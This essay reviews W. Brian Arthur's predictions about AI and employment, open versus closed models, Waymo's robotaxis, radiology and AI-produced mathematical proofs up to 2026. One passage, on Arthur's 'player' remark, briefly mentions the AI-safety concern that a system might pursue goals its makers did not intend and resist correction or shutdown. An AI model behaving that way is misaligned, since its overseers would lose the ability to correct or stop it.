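Three or four months is very little time to build a monopoly, so the record supports what Arthur said about commodities. But the open models have not caught up. In Raschka's figures, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when Meta released it in 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026. The true gap may be larger, because laboratories can have better models they have not released.

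"Public domain" is also too strong a description. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best open model costs 60% as much as the leading closed one, but that none of 16 notable open releases came with a full account of its training data. Other people can run and adapt these models but cannot rebuild them from scratch. Mozilla campaigns for open software, so it had no reason to play down how open these models are.

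Increasing returns may still take hold again. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI newsletter Interconnects, suggests that closed laboratories could pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. This is Arthur's mechanism, in which more users make a better model, which attracts more users. For now, Interconnects describes a market in which the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and open models lower the cost of each task once they can do it. This looks like Arthur's succession of temporary lock-ins, except that a few months separate them instead of the years he had imagined.

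None of this helps workers whom the software replaces. Interconnects predicts that open models will spread mainly in repetitive automation, including the back-office processes that Arthur placed in the second economy. A free program threatens a bookkeeper at least as much as an expensive one, and probably more, because a monopolist's high price would slow adoption. Commoditization passes the gains on to customers as lower prices, which are worth most to people who still have an income. It also leaves governments fewer large profits to tax to fund a basic income. Arthur treated the spread of machine intelligence and the sharing of output as separate subjects, and he did not discuss how cheap intelligence might make output harder to share.

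### Conversations of 2019 and 2020

The Santa Fe Institute's podcast, Complexity, published a conversation with Arthur in two parts, the second in January 2020. In the first part, Arthur discussed economic theory and the evolution of technology, but not jobs. He also explained what economists call fundamental uncertainty, using the example of a driverless trucking company. Its founders do not know how the technology will work, who their competitors will be, or what regulators and other drivers will accept, and they cannot even put probabilities on these things.

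Forecasts of employment, including Arthur's own, face the same difficulty. He told Andreessen and Chokshi that the best he could hope for was to notice within two or three years that the game had changed. Around 2010 he had foreseen that cheap sensors would matter, but not that their data would lead to clever algorithms. On this view, it was equally rash to call a basic income almost certain and to be sure, as Andreessen was, that new work would always turn up.

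According to the programme's notes, *W. Brian Arthur (Part 2) on The Future of The Economy* covered what Arthur foresaw as AI "increasingly devoured" the labour market and the financial system. The quoted phrase is the programme's. The similarly brief summary of Human Centered's *The Complexity Economist*, a conversation with the journalist John Markoff from around the same time, mentions society's struggle with "distributive economics in an age of increasing productivity".

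In *#179 W. Brian Arthur*, a What Got You There interview from his year at a Stanford research centre in 2019–20, Arthur told the host, Sean DeLaney, that he would not want to call any job immune. This went further than his 2017 essay, in which he had expected work requiring empathy to remain. He repeated that the economy was moving rapidly from producing more to "who gets what", and complained that people were thinking far too little about how AI would affect them, as they were about climate change. He sounded less cheerful than when he had told Andreessen that things were going quite well. He said that the future might be wonderful or bad, and that how people would fit into it was "yet to be determined".

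DeLaney asked how a young person should prepare. Arthur recommended a really good education, a technical one if possible, and then warned that even engineering and medicine might go out of date quickly. He called his advice "a lame answer". Recommending a technical education was odd for someone who had expected empathy to protect jobs.

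## 2025 and 2026: generative AI and the record of his forecasts

About five years after warning DeLaney that engineering might go out of date, Arthur gave a rough date for this in a video conversation with Long Chen, president of Luohan Academy. The academy is a research institute with an address in an Alibaba business park in Hangzhou, and Arthur belongs to its committee. *What Makes Us Human* (Arthur and Chen, 2025), which the academy published in March 2025, covers AI's place in history, whether it thinks, and what it will leave for people to do. The academy edited the English text, so its exact wording is less reliable than that of Arthur's essays.

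### Printing again

Chen asked how Arthur ranked the recent advances in AI. Arthur said that a new technology remakes the economy every 15 to 20 years, as mainframe computers, e-commerce and cloud computing had done. He put AI in a rarer class, with the discovery of the New World, the railways and above all the printing press. He thought someone looking back from 2100 would name AI as the obvious economic event of the 2020s.

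Arthur had already compared machine intelligence with printing in 2017, five years before the date he gives for the birth of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, designs or program code. The comparison is therefore little help in showing what he thought generative AI had added. His examples are more helpful. The programs he described in 2017 recognized a face or picked out a loan offer, while those he described in 2025 drafted real estate contracts, designed mechanical tools and wrote software.

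Arthur expected the changes to take 10 to 15 years, or even 25 to 40, to materialize fully. Counted from 2025, that means between 2035 and 2065, so almost no evidence available now could refute the forecast.

He predicted that generative AI would partially automate the work of lawyers, architects, engineers and machine designers. This is a milder claim than in his 2017 essay, where he wrote that external intelligence was making human activities obsolete bit by bit. But the published text also has him suggesting that people might end up working "just four hours a week". That figure is too doubtful to rely on, because partial automation would hardly remove nine-tenths of a 40-hour week. He may have said four days a week or four hours a day, the latter being close to Keynes's 15-hour week.

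In the published conversation, Arthur worried about people losing their pride. For centuries people have taken satisfaction in difficult work such as designing machines or doing mathematics, and he expected that machines might surpass them at it within 20 years. He did not discuss how people with so little paid work would get an income, and he mentioned neither a basic income nor the distributive era. He had also raised the loss of meaning in 2017, but as one of several questions near the end of an essay about access to goods.

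Arthur had no firm answer to what would remain. He suggested that people can love, hate and feel shame, which machines currently cannot, and that the West might learn from Confucian, Buddhist and Taoist thought. Although he worried about losing the satisfaction of building things, he also said he looked forward to an AI that could design a 50-storey skyscraper and direct the machines that pour the concrete.

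### The washing machine and the "player"

When Chen asked whether AI can think, Arthur said that it does a form of reasoning and may solve problems better than people do, but that he did not believe it was conscious or genuinely thinking. He compared it to a washing machine, which washes clothes as a person would, though no one calls it a person.

Arthur had also set consciousness aside in 2011. The comparison works well for his argument about jobs, because someone who washes clothes for a living loses the same income to a washing machine whether or not it can think.

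The washing machine comparison works less well for danger, because people don't worry about washing machines getting out of control. Arthur also told Chen that technology itself seemed to have become a "player", and that people must make sure this trend does not get out of control. The two remarks fit together if the player is technology as a whole, which Arthur had described in *The Nature of Technology* as evolving out of its own earlier forms. Losing control would then mean that technology changes faster than societies can govern it. AI safety researchers usually mean that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and that they cannot correct it or switch it off. Arthur did not say which he meant.

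He also did not explain how control might fail, how anyone would notice, or what could prevent it. He urged countries to be very cautious in developing and adopting AI, "leaving no room for risks". No technology could meet that standard, though the editing may have made his wording stricter. Later in the same conversation he said that government intervention has limited effect on how technology evolves, because people keep discovering new phenomena to build on. If so, it is unclear what a cautious country should do. He also expected AI to take over city traffic lights and air traffic control within five to ten years, but he proposed no test that such a system should pass first, although a failure could kill hundreds of people. His warning is sincere but still too general to debate as a view on AI safety.

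His later public activity adds little on this point. On 6 November 2025, Arthur gave the opening overview and closing reflection at a closed meeting in New York on technological risk, which he had helped organize. The unsigned abstract in the Santa Fe Institute's *The Age of Disruption* (2025) applies the idea of fundamental uncertainty, which Arthur had explained on the institute's podcast, to firms and governments that cannot foresee the next technology. It lists products that fail, rivals that capture a market, nations that compete to dominate a technology, and solutions that create new problems, but does not mention loss of control over AI or unemployment. Similarly, the recent talk topics on Arthur's website are how AI will rebuild industries and how businesses should adapt. Because businesses hire keynote speakers, these topics may reflect what they will pay to hear more than what he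 thinks about most.

### Driverless cars in Los Angeles

In 2011 Arthur wrote that if he were driving in Los Angeles in 15 years' time, he would likely be in a driverless car that was communicating with the cars around it. As of 2026, when the 15 years ended, about half of the forecast has come true.

Google's self-driving car project was two years old when he wrote. It later became Waymo, which had around 100 driverless taxis in a 79-square-mile part of Los Angeles in January 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). Cai (2025) reported in *Waymo Launches First US Freeway Robotaxi Rides in California and Arizona* that on 12 November 2025 the company announced freeway rides for some passengers in Los Angeles and two other regions. By August 2026 it had roughly 3,000 vehicles in 11 cities and had completed more than 20 million trips. California had just cleared it to charge for driverless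 rides in 18 counties, Electrek (2026) reported. Tesla's competing service in the San Francisco Bay Area still had a person in the driver's seat.

Anyone in Waymo's Los Angeles service area can hail the kind of car Arthur described, but most people on the road there are still driving. Waymo's entire national fleet is less than 0.1% of the number of cars registered in Los Angeles County. According to *Waymo launches services with cheaper robotaxis in Los Angeles* (2026), Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in April 2026 after several drove into standing water, and in May it suspended freeway rides because of flooded roads and construction zones.

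Arthur's expectation that the cars would coordinate with one another has fared worse. Built In describes a car that relies on its own cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, and on an onboard AI system that interprets their data. It could hardly work otherwise, since nearly every car around it has a human driver and sends no signals beyond brake lights and indicators. Waymo may well alert the rest of its cars when one of them finds a closed road. That would still be far from the traffic Arthur imagined in 2017, which also included special lanes and road markers that communicate with the cars.

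Waymo's system is less like a self-organizing network than like a single trained driver copied into 3,000 cars. That makes it much closer to the "library" of intelligent functions in his idea of external intelligence. But copying has a drawback he did not mention. If the shared software misjudges flooded roads, the fault can affect the whole fleet rather than one driver.

Arthur told Chen that he expected, in his lifetime, to sit in a car without a steering wheel. He could probably do so now, since Amazon's Zoox builds such cars. The August 2026 news that Zoox would begin charging passengers was about Las Vegas, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*. Arthur also suggested that driverless cars could eliminate the risk of accidents, which looks much too hopeful after the recall.

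Waymo took 17 years to grow from a Google project to 3,000 taxis. *Waymo Wins Approval for Wider Robotaxi Service Across California* (Curry, 2026) explains that even with permission to enter more counties, the company must set up depots and charging facilities before it can carry passengers there. A range of 10 to 40 years is believable for a technology that needs vehicles, buildings and regulators' approval.

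### Radiologists and mathematicians

Arthur was too early about radiologists. In 2017 he wrote that algorithms were already replacing them and could often do the job better. He gave no figures, and in 2025 American hospitals were still complaining that they could not find enough radiologists, though that shortage may not last until 2035. Besides interpreting scans, radiologists advise other doctors on which scan to order, perform biopsies and take responsibility for the diagnosis. If software makes each scan quicker to read, hospitals may order more of them. The partial automation Arthur described to Chen fits radiology much better than replacement does, though he did not say that he had revised his view.

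He made the opposite mistake with mathematicians, allowing 20 years for machines to surpass them. On 6 October 2026, about 19 months after the conversation appeared, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, called it one of the biggest days in the history of mathematics. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had spent years trying to prove one of the results, the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that for many optimization problems, no fast method can do even slightly better than a standard approximation, unless a huge class of seemingly hard problems turns out to be easy.

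In November, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, an extension of the most famous open question about prime numbers (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof came with 17.4 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks every step. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Valiant's conjecture. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) described the conjecture as a long-recognized warm-up for the P versus NP problem.

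Arthur gave 20 years as an outer limit, so these proofs do not contradict him. But he described a change to prepare for over the next two decades, and in solving clearly stated problems, that change had largely happened in less than two years. Mathematicians also choose which questions are worth asking and explain answers to one another. Aaronson reported in October that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the new proofs, and he expected people to need years to understand the Riemann proof.

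Moshkovitz's reaction comes close to what Arthur was worried about. She found the Unique Games paper so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help, and called its central construction "some alien craziness". She still thought there might be a more natural proof, and she could imagine a future that would be "heavenly if you have vision/creative ideas", with AI to check them and carry them out. Her reaction shows the loss of a career's main goal, but also some remaining work that a mathematician could be proud of.

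The proofs also make Arthur's 2017 description of intelligent algorithms as associations, "not genius deductions", out of date. A proof that Lean accepts is a deduction in the strictest sense, because each step must follow from fixed rules. One could still say that the models *find* their steps by association, guessing from past examples which move looks promising and dropping the ones that fail, as human mathematicians often do. But matching patterns in the existing literature would tend to produce the answers experts already expect, and one of OpenAI's October results, on building quantum operations with the help of an oracle, was the opposite of what most specialists had expected.

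His description was fair for the face recognition and translation programs of its time, and by 2025 he was instead describing "a form of reasoning". If anything, the change strengthens his argument about jobs. Software that could only link patterns to responses threatened a loan officer's work much more than that of an engineer who has to derive something new. It is now harder to name office work that machines could not do in principle.

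### What had happened to jobs

Employment has so far changed more slowly than mathematics did, as one would expect. A mathematician who uses an AI model can release a proof as soon as the checker accepts it, but a law firm that buys the same model has to reorganize its staff, reassure its clients and decide who is liable for mistakes.

The effect also looks narrower than Arthur expected. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, co-written by Erik Brynjolfsson, from whom Arthur had borrowed the example of the horses, examines employment in occupations exposed to AI. Its August 2026 revision, which used a larger dataset than the first version, found no general loss of jobs to AI, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab summarized it as showing "No Widespread Displacement". But the employment gap the study associates with AI had widened to 19% for young workers.

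Employers can create such a gap without dismissing anyone, by hiring fewer beginners. In Arthur's essays, machines instead take over the work of clerks and typists who already have jobs. If employers hired fewer beginners, different people would have to live through the lag he described to Andreessen. Unemployment pay generally goes to people who have lost a job, so a graduate who never gets a first one may receive nothing. The basic income that Arthur expected in 2017 would reach both the graduate and the worker who lost a job.
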